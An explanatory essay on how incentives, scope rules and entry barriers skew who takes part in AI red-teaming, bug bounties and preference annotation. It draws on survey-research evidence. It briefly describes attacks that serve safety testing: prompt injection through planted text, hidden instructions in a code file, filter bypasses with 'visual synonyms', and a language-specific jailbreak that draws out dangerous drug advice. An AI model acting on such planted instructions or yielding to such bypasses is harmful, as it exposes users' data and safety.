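# How Incentives Skew Who Takes Part in AI Red-Teaming and Feedback

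## Who tests and rates AI systems, and what they are offered

AI red-teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developer can fix the fault. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which had some of its own forces play the Soviet enemy in war games. Computer security later borrowed it for people who break into a network to find its weaknesses. AI developers now test chatbots and software agents in much the same way, using outsiders as well as their own staff. They pay strangers for reports of faults, invite experts to probe unreleased models and open their models to public contests. They also hire people to compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and they train the model on those choices.

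Most of these outsiders can say no, so who does the work depends heavily on what they are offered. The pool is the people who take part in a bounty, red-teaming exercise or annotation project, and the target population is the people whose experience or judgment it should cover. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, the target population might be everyone who asks it one. For a test of safeguards against biological weapons, it is a small number of skilled people who intend harm. Participation bias is the difference between what the pool shows and what the target population would have shown.

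### Three kinds of pool

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid fault they report, usually with higher payments for more severe faults, so the developer doesn't have to find the testers itself. OpenAI opened a bounty for security flaws in April 2023 and had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty for harms that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). One example is prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent and makes it leak private data. The public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. OpenAI handles some jailbreaks in private campaigns on particular harms, such as dangerous biology.

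Red-teaming programmes and contests assign testers to a chosen model, often for a fixed period. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six publicly documented exercises and found that the testers were handpicked experts, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and language models that attack themselves. The human teams vary widely in size and skill. Gillespie and colleagues mention more than 50 experts for OpenAI's GPT-4, several hundred untrained crowdworkers for an early Anthropic model, and over 2,000 volunteers at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023.

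In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list four things outside testers provide that a developer's own staff cannot. Outsiders discover new risks. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Outsiders also find ways around defences, as when testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its filter on sexual content with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. They bring knowledge of medicine, law or regional politics. They also give the assessment some independence, though less when the developer picks the testers and binds them to secrecy.

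Models now also do part of the searching. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside security firm, Cathedral, would use those models to attack its systems. People still choose what to attack, so the make-up of the pool of testers still matters.

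In preference annotation, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to train it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such ratings. Asked whether it knew who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer. A developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

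Developers collect people's choices about answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that these choices substitute for such a formula. Ideally, the answers come from the model being trained, which makes the choices more expensive and complex to collect.

### Five steps from offer to pool

A person has to hear of the offer, be eligible for it, accept it, keep working, and have their contribution counted. People drop out at each step for different reasons.

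Lindiwe is a hypothetical hospital pharmacist in Durban who has noticed that a chatbot gives advice in Zulu about dangerous drug combinations that it refuses to give in English. She has found a jailbreak, though she would not call it that. In this example, the developer runs a private bounty for medical jailbreaks, on terms like those of real programmes.

Lindiwe would first have to hear of a bounty, and news of bounties travels among people who already do this kind of work or care about it. OpenAI's security bounty ran on Bugcrowd, a platform for bounty hunters. It was also listed as *Bug Bounty Program*, under "AI safety & policy" and "Information security", on an opportunities board of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good. Lindiwe reads neither site, and most people like her would probably drop out at this stage because they never heard of the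 bounty, not because they declined it.

Even if a cousin forwards her the link, Lindiwe must still be eligible. For its private Bio Bounty, OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires an existing ChatGPT account. Lindiwe has an account, but she works at a hospital and has never attacked software, so her acceptance would depend on whether the assessor wants security credentials or pharmacists. The people who screen applicants are also under growing pressure. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

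If the developer lets her in, she has to accept its terms, which can include a non-disclosure agreement, as the Bio Bounty's do. Signing one is routine for a professional tester, but Lindiwe would like to be free to warn the other pharmacists on her ward, so she may decide not to sign.

Lindiwe then has to keep trying. In spring 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its main prize for the first "universal" jailbreak, a single prompt that gets answers to all five test questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial success. Lindiwe's prompt works on two of the five questions. After three weekends on the other three, with no promise of any money, she could reasonably stop.

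Finally, staff sort the reports Lindiwe sends in, and scope rules decide which ones qualify. OpenAI's public safety bounty rejects general bypasses of content policy that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. It considers other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. The write-up also matters, and Lindiwe has never written a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that isolates a bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. OpenAI's security bounty now pays a bonus for high-quality reports, and Pogorelec notes that the company values a reliable proof of concept.

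Annotation has the same five steps: a job posting, a qualification test, a wage, the temptation to quit, and checks on the quality of the ratings. For these checks, Liu and colleagues describe statistical methods that give each annotator a reliability score. The score is higher the more closely the annotator's choices follow a scale of quality that all annotators are assumed to share. Someone with unusual but consistent tastes could therefore get a low score, and their ratings could count for less.

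Small differences at each step multiply. As a made-up example, suppose security professionals have an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the five steps and pharmacists have a 60 percent chance. About 33 percent of the security professionals (0.8 to the fifth power) and 8 percent of the pharmacists (0.6 to the fifth power) would end up in the results, a fourfold difference even though no single step looks very unfair. Real figures would have to come from the developers, and Feffer and colleagues found that developers follow no common standard in reporting on their red-teaming.

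### What attracts people and what puts them off

Pay is the most visible attraction, and its form varies widely. Annotators and crowdworkers typically earn a wage or a fee per task. Bounty hunters are paid only if they succeed, though the reward can be large, so bounties suit people who can afford to earn nothing.

Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies reward outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars" (API credits are prepaid use of the company's models). OpenAI (2025) promises to credit researchers who report security flaws, and it publishes records of the flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Early access to an unreleased model is also valuable, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives testers an unfair head start in research or business. All of these rewards are worth most to people with a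 career in the field.

Mission is the wish to make AI safer, or to protect some group from it. It can bring in people who would not take part for money or reputation, such as many of the volunteers at public events. It presumably also selects for people who already have views about which dangers are real.

Despite these attractions, legal risk, secrecy terms and unpaid time discourage some people from taking part. Anyone who attacks a system that belongs to someone else faces legal risk. A bounty's published scope gives permission for some tests, but OpenAI requires that tests involving MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, also comply with the terms of service of any third party. A tester whose employer has lawyers can work close to the limits of what is allowed, but a student on a visa may prefer not to. Secrecy terms deter academics who need to publish and campaigners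 who want to speak publicly. Unpaid work is hardest for people with little spare time.

The fourth burden on testers is distressing material. A tester may have to play a trafficker or a racist harasser and then read the model's replies. Content moderators, who do similar work, have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, though Gillespie and colleagues say there is little empirical research on red-teamers themselves. Ahmad and colleagues consider the risk of harm especially worrying for members of marginalised groups. If they are right, the testers best placed to recognise abuse of their own group are also most at risk when they look for it, and some will stay away. When nobody used the therapists on call at one public event, the organisers took this as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues object that participants may have needed help without seeking it. The organisers' count also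 leaves out anyone who stayed at home to avoid distressing material.

That these attractions and costs exist is well documented. How strongly each of them sorts people is mostly inference from the terms on offer.

### Estimating and searching

A lopsided pool does one kind of damage to annotation and another kind to red-teaming, because annotation estimates something and red-teaming searches for something.

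Annotation estimates what people prefer. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the usual starting point according to Liu and colleagues, every answer has a hidden score r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward model is trained by inferring scores for answers from raters' choices between them. A hypothetical chatbot has equal numbers of novice and expert users. If 80 percent of novices and 30 percent of experts prefer a step-by-step answer to a terse one, then 55 percent of all users prefer it, and it should score 0.20 higher than the terse answer. But if three-quarters of the raters are experts, only 42.5 percent of choices favour the step-by-step answer. It then scores 0.30 lower than the terse one, and training pushes the chatbot towards terse answers that most of its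 users don't want. Hiring ten times as many raters from the same source would make the scores more precise but would not correct this error. The skewed pool would do no harm if novices and experts had the same preferences.

A red team needs only one tester to find a given fault. If each Zulu-speaking tester has a one in five chance of finding the Zulu jailbreak described earlier, and nobody else has any chance, two hundred testers without a Zulu speaker will never find it. Adding ten Zulu speakers gives an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one of them will. In an annotation project, adding ten raters to two hundred could change a percentage by five points at most.

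A red team should be judged by its coverage, the share of a system's failure types that it finds at least once, so it does not have to resemble the public. Two hundred practised jailbreakers would very likely find more technical faults than two hundred adults picked at random, so the skew helps there. The skew does harm when nobody in the pool has the knowledge needed to find a fault, or so few people have it that finding the fault depends on luck.

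That damage is also harder to see. A developer that knows three-quarters of its raters are experts can give the novices' choices more weight, but it can't do the same for reports that nobody sent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stressed after a 2024 workshop on AI testing that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't prove that there are none. When a test finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the wrong people may have tested it.

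Some evidence suggests that the type of team matters. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with limited time tended to stick to risks for which harmful output was easy to produce, and may have left harder ones untested, while experts went into more detail. But the experts often had more time, and sometimes had models without safeguards, so these cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to who the testers were.

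Some projects combine the two jobs. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, both attacked the model and judged how harmful its replies were. Developers also reuse what testers find. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI had GPT-4 write prompts similar to its red-teamers' for an automated test of the image generator DALL-E 3. Such a test may also miss faults that no red-teamer thought of. Red-teaming searches for faults and doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use, though the two are easily confused. If four in ten attacks at a contest succeed, that rate applies to those attackers under those rules and gives very little indication of how often the model will fail a pharmacist in Durban.

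## What survey research shows about incentives and who responds

Survey researchers have spent decades studying how an offer changes who accepts it, because most of the people they invite are free to refuse. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers from five leading economics journals and found that, on average, half of the people invited to surveys that researchers ran themselves didn't take part. Nearly half of the papers didn't discuss how this might affect their results. Survey researchers call participation bias "nonresponse bias". They can often measure it better than an AI developer can, because a good survey starts from a list of people, and some lists can be linked to job and earnings records that also cover the people who never answered.

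### Why people say yes

Money is only one reason people take part in surveys. *Paying Respondents for Survey Participation* (Singer and Kulka, 2002) describes a study of 140 members of a German survey panel. About 31 percent gave altruistic reasons, such as the survey's usefulness. 38 percent mentioned the survey itself, for example an interesting topic, and 30 percent had personal reasons, such as having promised to take part. Most people probably have several reasons at once.

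*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) tries to explain how such reasons combine. A request has many features, including its topic, sponsor, length and payment. Boyle, Berman and colleagues sum up the theory in three terms in *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys* (2019). Leverage is how much a feature matters to a particular person. Salience is how much the request stresses it. Valence is whether the feature pushes that person towards or away from taking part.

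In the earlier example of a private bounty for medical jailbreaks, a professional bug hunter may care a lot about the prize and hardly at all about the secrecy agreement, while Lindiwe, the hospital pharmacist, cares mostly about protecting patients. An announcement with the prize in its headline will appeal more to the bug hunter, and one that opens with the patients may appeal more to Lindiwe. The developer could change who responds by rewriting the announcement, without changing any of the terms.

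Singer later proposed a simpler rule in *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, that people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. Leverage-salience theory is more useful for studying who joins, because it allows the same payment to affect people differently. Singer and Kulka describe incentives as compensation for missing motives, such as interest in the topic or a sense of civic duty. If that is right, money should have the most effect on people who have little other reason to answer. They report some support for this from an analysis of 39 experiments with telephone and face-to-face surveys. Each dollar raised the response rate by about a third of a percentage point, and incentives had significantly larger effects in surveys that few people would have answered without them.

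In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Presser and Dipko drew three predictions from the theory. People should cooperate more often when a topic interests them. Money should narrow the gap in cooperation between interested and uninterested people. Where interest affects who answers, it should also distort the survey's statistics.

Their experiment compared five survey topics, two incentive conditions and samples from five populations with known attributes related to the topics. For instance, researchers could invite some teachers to a survey about schools and others to a survey about something unrelated, then compare how many cooperated. They would use being a teacher as a proxy for interest in schools, because they can't ask people who refuse a survey how interesting they found it.

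Boyle and colleagues asked nearly 2,000 members of a web panel how important it would be for them to take part in government surveys on seven topics. They then asked each person how likely they would be to answer a survey on one topic they had rated as important and, if there was one, on a topic they had rated as unimportant. They report that Groves considered this design second best to sending the same person several independent requests that differed only in topic, which is impossible because earlier requests can affect how people respond to later ones. When people considered a topic very important, 47 percent said they would definitely take part, compared with 10 percent for a somewhat important topic and 5 percent for one that was "not too important". Using a rule of thumb from market research to turn intentions into behaviour, Boyle and colleagues estimated response rates of 58 percent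 for very important topics and 10 percent for topics of no importance. The exact rates are not very reliable, because they are based on stated intentions and everyone in the study had already joined a survey panel, but the size of the gap still fits the prediction that interest raises cooperation.

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes evidence that nonresponse can distort statistics on volunteering. The American Time Use Survey draws its sample from people who have already answered another government survey, which has a supplement on volunteering. Researchers could therefore compare the volunteering of people who did and didn't respond to the second survey. Volunteers responded at higher rates. As response rates fell over the years, volunteers probably became a growing share of respondents, which could explain why surveys did not show volunteering in decline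 when other measures of civic life were falling. The difference also appeared within demographic groups, so giving some groups more weight could not correct it. Public red-teaming events also recruit volunteers, so a similar skew there would be unsurprising, though this is an inference from surveys.

### How uneven participation distorts an average

Participation propensity is the probability that a given person takes part under a given offer. Call it p, and let y be the trait that a researcher wants to measure. For a yes-or-no trait, y is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. People with a high p make up more of the pool than of the target population, so the expected average in the pool is roughly mean(p × y) / mean(p). Subtracting the true average, mean(y), gives the bias:

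bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

The covariance, Cov(p, y), measures whether p and y rise and fall together. It is positive if people with the trait are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if participation is unrelated to the trait. If the covariance is zero, there is no bias at any response rate. Otherwise, the lower the average propensity, the larger the bias. The formula is approximate because chance also affects who takes part.

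In this made-up example, a developer wants to know what share of 1,000 potential testers use its chatbot mainly in a language other than English. This group includes 10 percent of the 200 security specialists (20 people) and 40 percent of the other 800 testers (320 people). The true share is therefore 340 out of 1,000, or 34 percent. The table shows what the developer would find under three offers.

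| Offer | Specialists who join | Others who join | Turnout | Estimated share | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reward | 10% (20 people) | 5% (40 people) | 6% | 30% | −4 points |
| Higher reward | 40% (80 people) | 8% (64 people) | 14.4% | 23.3% | −10.7 points |
| Equal appeal | 12% (24 people) | 12% (96 people) | 12% | 34% | 0 |

Under the modest reward, the covariance is −0.0024 and the average propensity is 0.06, which gives a bias of −0.04, or four percentage points too low. The higher reward multiplies turnout by 2.4, which alone would shrink the bias, but it also multiplies the covariance by 6.4 because specialists respond much more strongly to the money than everyone else. The bias therefore grows to almost 11 points. The number of non-specialists also rises, from 40 to 64, so a developer that looked only at sign-up numbers would see improvement in both groups.

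The bias here depends on the ratio between the two groups' likelihood of taking part. If the higher reward had doubled both likelihoods, to 20 and 10 percent, the estimate would have stayed at 30 percent. When the reward appeals equally to both groups, the estimate is right on average, even though 88 percent of people don't take part.

Weighting can correct this particular skew. A developer that knows specialists make up a fifth of the target population can give their answers a fifth of the weight, which produces an estimate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. This works because, among both specialists and everyone else, the people who joined resemble those who didn't.

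Now suppose that the developer announces the higher reward only in English. Among the 800 people who aren't specialists, 10 percent of those who mainly use English join (48 people), but only 5 percent of those who mainly use another language do (16 people). Turnout in this group is still 8 percent, but the share of its participants who mainly use another language falls from 40 percent to 25 percent. Weighting by profession now produces an estimate of 22 percent, which is 12 points too low even though the weights are correct. Survey researchers call this selection on unobservables, meaning that participants differ from nonparticipants in ways that the researcher's background data do not capture.

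### A randomised test in Norway

It is hard to check whether this happens with real people, because that requires knowing how people who didn't respond would have answered. Dutz and colleagues found a survey where they could check. In spring 2020 Statistics Norway, the national statistics agency, ran a survey about how the Covid lockdown had affected work. It drew a random sample of 10,000 adults from the whole population and invited 92 percent of them to answer online. It could also link everyone in the sample, including those who ignored the survey, to official records of employment and earnings.

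The agency randomly assigned each person a 0, 1, 5, 7 or 10 percent chance of receiving a prepaid card worth 1,000 Norwegian kroner (about $110) if they completed the survey. With no incentive, 45.7 percent took part, compared with 47.5 and 47.6 percent of those offered a 1 and 5 percent chance, and 51.7 and 51.6 percent of those offered a 7 and 10 percent chance. Dutz and colleagues combined these groups into no-, low- and high-incentive arms.

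The high incentive produced the highest response rate, the usual measure of a survey's quality, but official records showed that it gave a more distorted picture of earnings than offering nothing. Before the lockdown, the average adult in Norway earned $3,096 a month. Participants offered nothing earned about $570 more than that, and those offered the high incentive earned about $930 more.

Employment fell by seven percentage points after the lockdown began, but an error of this kind could have hidden the fall from the government. In the high-incentive arm, 58 percent of participants had jobs after the lockdown began. The true employment rate before it was 57 percent, so an official who compared the two figures would have concluded that employment had barely changed.

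The bias grew because of marginal participants, the people who joined only because the offer was improved. Researchers can't identify them individually, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate what they are like as a group. With no incentive, 45.7 percent of people took part and 7.5 percent of those had applied for unemployment benefits, so participants who had applied made up 3.4 percent of everyone invited. With the high incentive, 51.6 percent took part and 10.4 percent of those had applied, or 5.4 percent of everyone invited. The high incentive therefore added 5.9 percentage points of participants, and about 1.9 of those points, roughly a third, were people who had applied for benefits. Using the full data, Dutz and colleagues estimate the share at 31.9 percent, compared with 7.5 percent among people who took part without an incentive.

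This calculation assumes that everyone who would answer for free would also answer if offered money. That seems safe for a short survey, but it may be less safe for an AI project that relies on volunteers, some of whom might dislike being paid.

Marginal participants had also earned an estimated $6,806 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,666 for people who took part without an incentive. If participants in the high-incentive arm earned about $4,030 on average and the whole population earned $3,096, the people who still didn't answer must have earned about $2,100. The incentive drew in people who were even less like the nonparticipants than the original participants were.

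The estimates for marginal participants are noisy because they rest on a difference of only six percentage points in turnout. The $6,806 estimate has a standard error of $1,740, and the group's estimated employment rate is an impossible 102 percent. The differences in job losses are statistically firmer. Dutz and colleagues wrote of "strong evidence" in the working paper's abstract, but of "evidence of substantial bias" in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

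Dutz and colleagues found that weighting did little good. Adjusting for the characteristics of each participant's municipality barely changed the results, and adjusting for age, gender, immigration status and years of schooling often made them less accurate. In the high-incentive arm, the second adjustment increased the survey's overstatement of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Marginal participants did not differ significantly from the others in any of these characteristics. A developer that checked the age, gender and education of its annotators could likewise find nothing wrong with a badly skewed pool.

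An incentive can change results through a selection effect, by changing who takes part, or through an effort effect, by changing what the same people do. In Norway, official records helped to separate the two. Survey answers about benefit applications matched the records for 98 percent of participants, and answers about living with children matched for 95 percent, with hardly any variation between incentive arms. The difference between the arms was therefore almost entirely a selection effect. The two effects will probably be harder to separate in AI red-teaming, because a larger bounty can both attract different testers and persuade existing ones to spend more time on the problem.

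### People who refuse and people who never see the offer

In the Norwegian results, the people still missing from the pool earned less than those in it, even though raising the incentive had moved the pool's earnings further above average. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between active nonparticipants, who saw the invitation and decided the reward was too small, and passive nonparticipants, who never saw it.

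The survey's reminder messages provided a way to test this explanation. About 7 percent of the sample joined only after a major reminder a week into the survey, with or without an incentive. They had earned $3,244 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,746 for people who joined before the reminder without needing an incentive and $6,766 for those who joined before it only because of the incentive. So the reminder brought in lower earners and the incentive brought in higher earners, probably because money attracted busy people with well-paid jobs and reminders reached people with weaker ties to work.

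Most methods for correcting nonresponse place people on a single scale of willingness to take part and assume that the missing people are more reluctant than those who joined last. Two standard methods of this type estimated employment before the lockdown at 77 and 83 percent, but the true figure was 57 percent. Dutz and colleagues built a model that separates seeing the invitation from accepting it. One version produced ranges that included the true value for five of the six outcomes they examined, while the single-scale equivalent missed all six.

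The new model doesn't work in every case. It requires assuming what share of people never saw the invitation, which the researchers set at 40 percent after consulting Statistics Norway. A stricter form of the model gave narrower ranges that were close to the true values for some outcomes. But it put average earnings before the lockdown between $4,171 and $4,376, further from the true $3,096 than the simple average of $3,795 among everyone who answered.

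AI projects need different measures to reach active and passive nonparticipants. A developer that wants more hospital pharmacists cannot reach those who have never heard of the programme by doubling its prize, and might do better to advertise in a pharmacists' newsletter. If most of the missing people are passive, a higher prize will mainly add more of the people who already read the announcements.

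*Science and survey management* describes a related idea that Groves and Heeringa call phase capacity. After a while, recruiting in the same way stops changing a survey's results. Improving them further may require a different approach that brings in different types of people.

### When money widens the gap and when it narrows it

As in Norway, incentives in a Swiss survey changed who took part in a way that weighting could not correct. Wing (2019), in *What Can Instrumental Variables Tell Us About Nonresponse In Household Surveys*, examined the 2011 Swiss Electoral Study, which also assigned incentives at random. The incentives raised the response rate substantially, and the people who took part because of them had more nationalist political opinions than those who would have taken part anyway. This difference remained after Wing weighted the participants to match the background characteristics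 of the target population.

Wing's study is closer to preference annotation than the Norwegian study is, because it concerns opinions rather than employment. It also leaves more uncertain, because there is no official register of nationalism. The difference between the two groups therefore doesn't by itself show which was closer to the Swiss public. If nationalists were underrepresented among the people who answered for free, the incentive may have improved the survey. Wing's result does show that an incentive can change the mix of opinions in a pool in ways that the usual background variables don't explain.

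In other cases money clearly helps. DeCamp and Manierre (2016), in *Money Will Solve the Problem*, invited 1,000 randomly chosen students at a large university in the American Midwest to take an online survey about "college behaviors". They offered nothing to 600 students, $2 to 250 and $5 to 150, credited to their student cards on completion. The response rate was 30.4 percent with no payment, 30.8 percent with $2 and 42.0 percent with $5, so the smaller payment had almost no effect.

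University records covered both the students who answered and those who did not. Among students offered nothing, women were 49 percent of those invited but 58 percent of those who answered, and students who lived on campus were 32 percent of those invited but 41 percent of those who answered. In the $5 group, women were 50 percent of those invited and 49 percent of those who answered, and the share living on campus differed by less than three points. Leverage-salience theory predicts this pattern. The survey appealed more to some students than to others, and $5 gave the rest a reason to reply.

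Still, the improvement was modest. Only 63 people answered in the $5 group, and their grades remained somewhat above average. There was also no sign that the more representative pool changed the survey's conclusions. Of 22 comparisons between the three groups' answers, only the one about cheating in exams showed a difference, and DeCamp and Manierre point out that one such result would be expected by chance. They also mention earlier studies in which incentives made online surveys less representative, including two where lotteries attracted a disproportionate number of women.

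An incentive reduces bias if it appeals most to underrepresented people, and increases bias if it appeals most to those who are already overrepresented. At the American university, women and students on campus were overrepresented, and the $5 appealed to men and students off campus. In Norway, people with higher earnings were overrepresented, and the incentive attracted people who earned even more.

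Incentives could either reduce or increase the overrepresentation of enthusiasts in AI red-teaming and feedback programmes. A guaranteed hourly wage might reduce it by bringing in people with no interest in AI safety. A large prize for a difficult jailbreak would probably increase it, because it appeals most to people who are already skilled and interested. The survey evidence makes both outcomes plausible but can't show which is more common in AI projects.

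### Why a high response rate is weak evidence

Higher response rates don't reliably reduce bias, so a developer can't solve the problem just by recruiting as many people as possible. In 2008, Groves and Peytcheva pooled surveys for which the true answers, or good substitutes for them, were available. They found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias in its estimates. Their analysis covered 959 estimates from 59 surveys with widely varying response rates, according to *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (Wagner, 2017).

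Many of the 959 estimates come from the same surveys, so they are not independent. Wagner describes a later analysis by Brick and Tourangeau, who combined the biases in each survey into a single score and compared the surveys. Their results partly depended on how they calculated that score. The exact strength of the relationship between response rates and bias is therefore uncertain, and it would be wrong to conclude that response rates never matter.

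The formula shows why the correlation can be so weak. The response rate gives the average propensity, but the bias also depends on the covariance, which can differ between questions in the same survey. A survey might badly overstate volunteering and still get the average age right. The National Research Council therefore treats nonresponse bias as a property of a particular estimate, not of a whole survey.

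Its examples show that a higher response rate does not always make a survey more accurate. Researchers compared a quick poll by the Pew Research Center, with a 25 percent response rate, with a more rigorous version that reached 50 percent. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight percentage points on the other seven. A Belgian health survey had a 61 percent response rate, but its estimate of poor health was 19 percent lower than that of the national census, which almost everyone answered. Ill people may have found it harder to take part, in which case health presumably affected both the decision to answer and the answers themselves.

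J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, used to advise that the risk of bias increases with the share of people who drop out. According to Dutz and colleagues, J-PAL revised this advice because of their study and now warns that a high participation rate does not necessarily mean a small bias. Similar caution applies when AI developers advertise how many people tested a model, because even a count of two thousand doesn't show whether the people who stayed away would have found or preferred something different.

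### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

A company that posts an open call for testers on its website doesn't know how many people saw it, so it can't calculate a response rate. Statistics Norway knew that 45.7 percent of its unpaid group took part because it had written to everyone in that group. Dutz and colleagues met the same problem as the company when they reviewed economics papers. They left out 35 percent of the papers based on their authors' own surveys, because those surveys did not draw a random sample from a known population and so had no comparable nonresponse rate. Statisticians, including Martinez, West and Andridge in The Survey Statistician (2026), are working on measures of bias for such cases. A developer could randomise the rewards it offers to its own mailing list, but it would learn nothing about people who aren't on the list.

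Many members of the target population also have a participation propensity of zero. They may not speak the language of the announcement or meet the entry requirements, or their employer may forbid outside work. Raising the reward would not lead these people to take part. Weighting can't correct for their absence either, because it uses participants to represent similar people who are absent, and no participant is similar to them. The bias formula still applies if the average includes everyone with a propensity of zero, but a developer usually can't count them.

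Survey rewards also differ from bounties. The best evidence that money raises participation comes from small sums that researchers pay in advance. Singer and Kulka cite an analysis of 38 mail surveys in which prepaid money raised response rates by an average of 19 percentage points, while promises of money or gifts on completion had no significant effect. The student survey shows that a promised payment can work online, but a bounty also depends on success.

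A survey lottery is closer to a bounty. Singer and Kulka suggest valuing a lottery at the prize divided by the number of participants. A $500 prize among 10,000 people is then worth five cents to each. In a bounty, the chance of winning depends on skill, so a $20,000 prize is worth an average of $2,000 to someone with a one in ten chance of winning and $20 to someone with a one in a thousand chance. Doubling the prize adds $2,000 for the first person and $20 for the second. A bounty, unlike a lottery, is therefore worth more to specialists, but this arithmetic doesn't show how strongly people respond to the difference.

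In most surveys each person also fills in one questionnaire, but one annotator may rate thousands of answers while another leaves after ten, and one bounty hunter can send in dozens of reports. For these projects, p in the bias formula should stand for a person's expected number of accepted contributions. A pool that looks balanced by headcount could be very unbalanced by number of ratings.

Red-teaming differs from survey research mainly in that a red team does not try to estimate an average. In the made-up example of 1,000 potential testers, the higher reward more than doubled the bias in the estimated share who mainly use a language other than English, but it also raised the expected number of such people in the pool from 18 to about 34. A developer looking for faults that appear only in other languages is better off with the higher reward, even though the resulting pool is less representative.

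That advantage holds only if the developer can take everyone who applies. Suppose it can take only 60 testers and picks them at random from the applicants. Under the modest reward, 60 people apply, and 18 of them mainly use another language. Under the higher reward, 144 people apply, but only about 14 of the 60 chosen would mainly use another language, so the developer would pay more and get fewer of the people who could find those faults.

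## Bug bounties: how prices, scope and entry rules select participants

The terms of a public bug bounty suit some people's skills and circumstances much better than others', even though the developer publishes them and pays anyone who meets them. AI developers took most of these terms from computer security, where the typical participant already knows how to test software.

### From scope to payment

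A bounty's scope is the list of faults that the developer will pay for, and it also gives testers some legal protection. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 leading testers on HackerOne, a large bounty platform. Nearly a quarter had kept a vulnerability to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. In the May 2026 policy for its public bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, though it alone decides who has done so.

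That bounty covers infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email instead. Residents of countries under US sanctions can't take part. A pharmacist in Tehran who found the same problem in Persian that Lindiwe found in Zulu would face both barriers, even if the reward were higher.

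Developers also disagree about what belongs in scope. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a code file, and a programmer asks an AI tool to review the file. OpenAI's safety bounty could pay for a report of this attack if the hidden text reliably hijacks the programmer's AI agent and makes it do something harmful. GitHub generally wouldn't, because the programmer chose to trust the file. A specialist in prompt injection therefore has more reason to test OpenAI's products than GitHub's.

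Developers price in-scope faults by severity. Google's main bounty sets maximum rewards according to the type of flaw and the importance of the affected system, as Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Reviewers can then add a bonus or subtract a penalty. GitHub gives branded merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but don't show a significant security risk. Such prices direct testers towards whatever the developer already considers serious. If the developer underrates a harm, such as dangerous medical advice in a language that few of its staff speak, testers have little financial reason to look for evidence that the harm is more serious.

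Several testers may find the same flaw. Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can reproduce, and pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Sridhar and Ng point out that bounty hunters hardly coordinate, so someone can do a lot of work and earn nothing. The risk is greater when a company is slow to fix flaws, and AI is probably increasing the risk further. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was shortening its disclosure window, the time it allows before making a flaw public, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to AI making it more likely that different people will find the same flaw.

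Paying only the first person to report a flaw favours people with good tools and plenty of free time. In a hypothetical case, a flaw pays $2,000 and takes 20 hours to find by hand. A tester would average $80 an hour if a fifth of such reports were duplicates, which earn nothing, and $40 if three-fifths were. At the higher duplicate rate, someone who could find the same flaw in an hour with an automated tool would still average $800 an hour.

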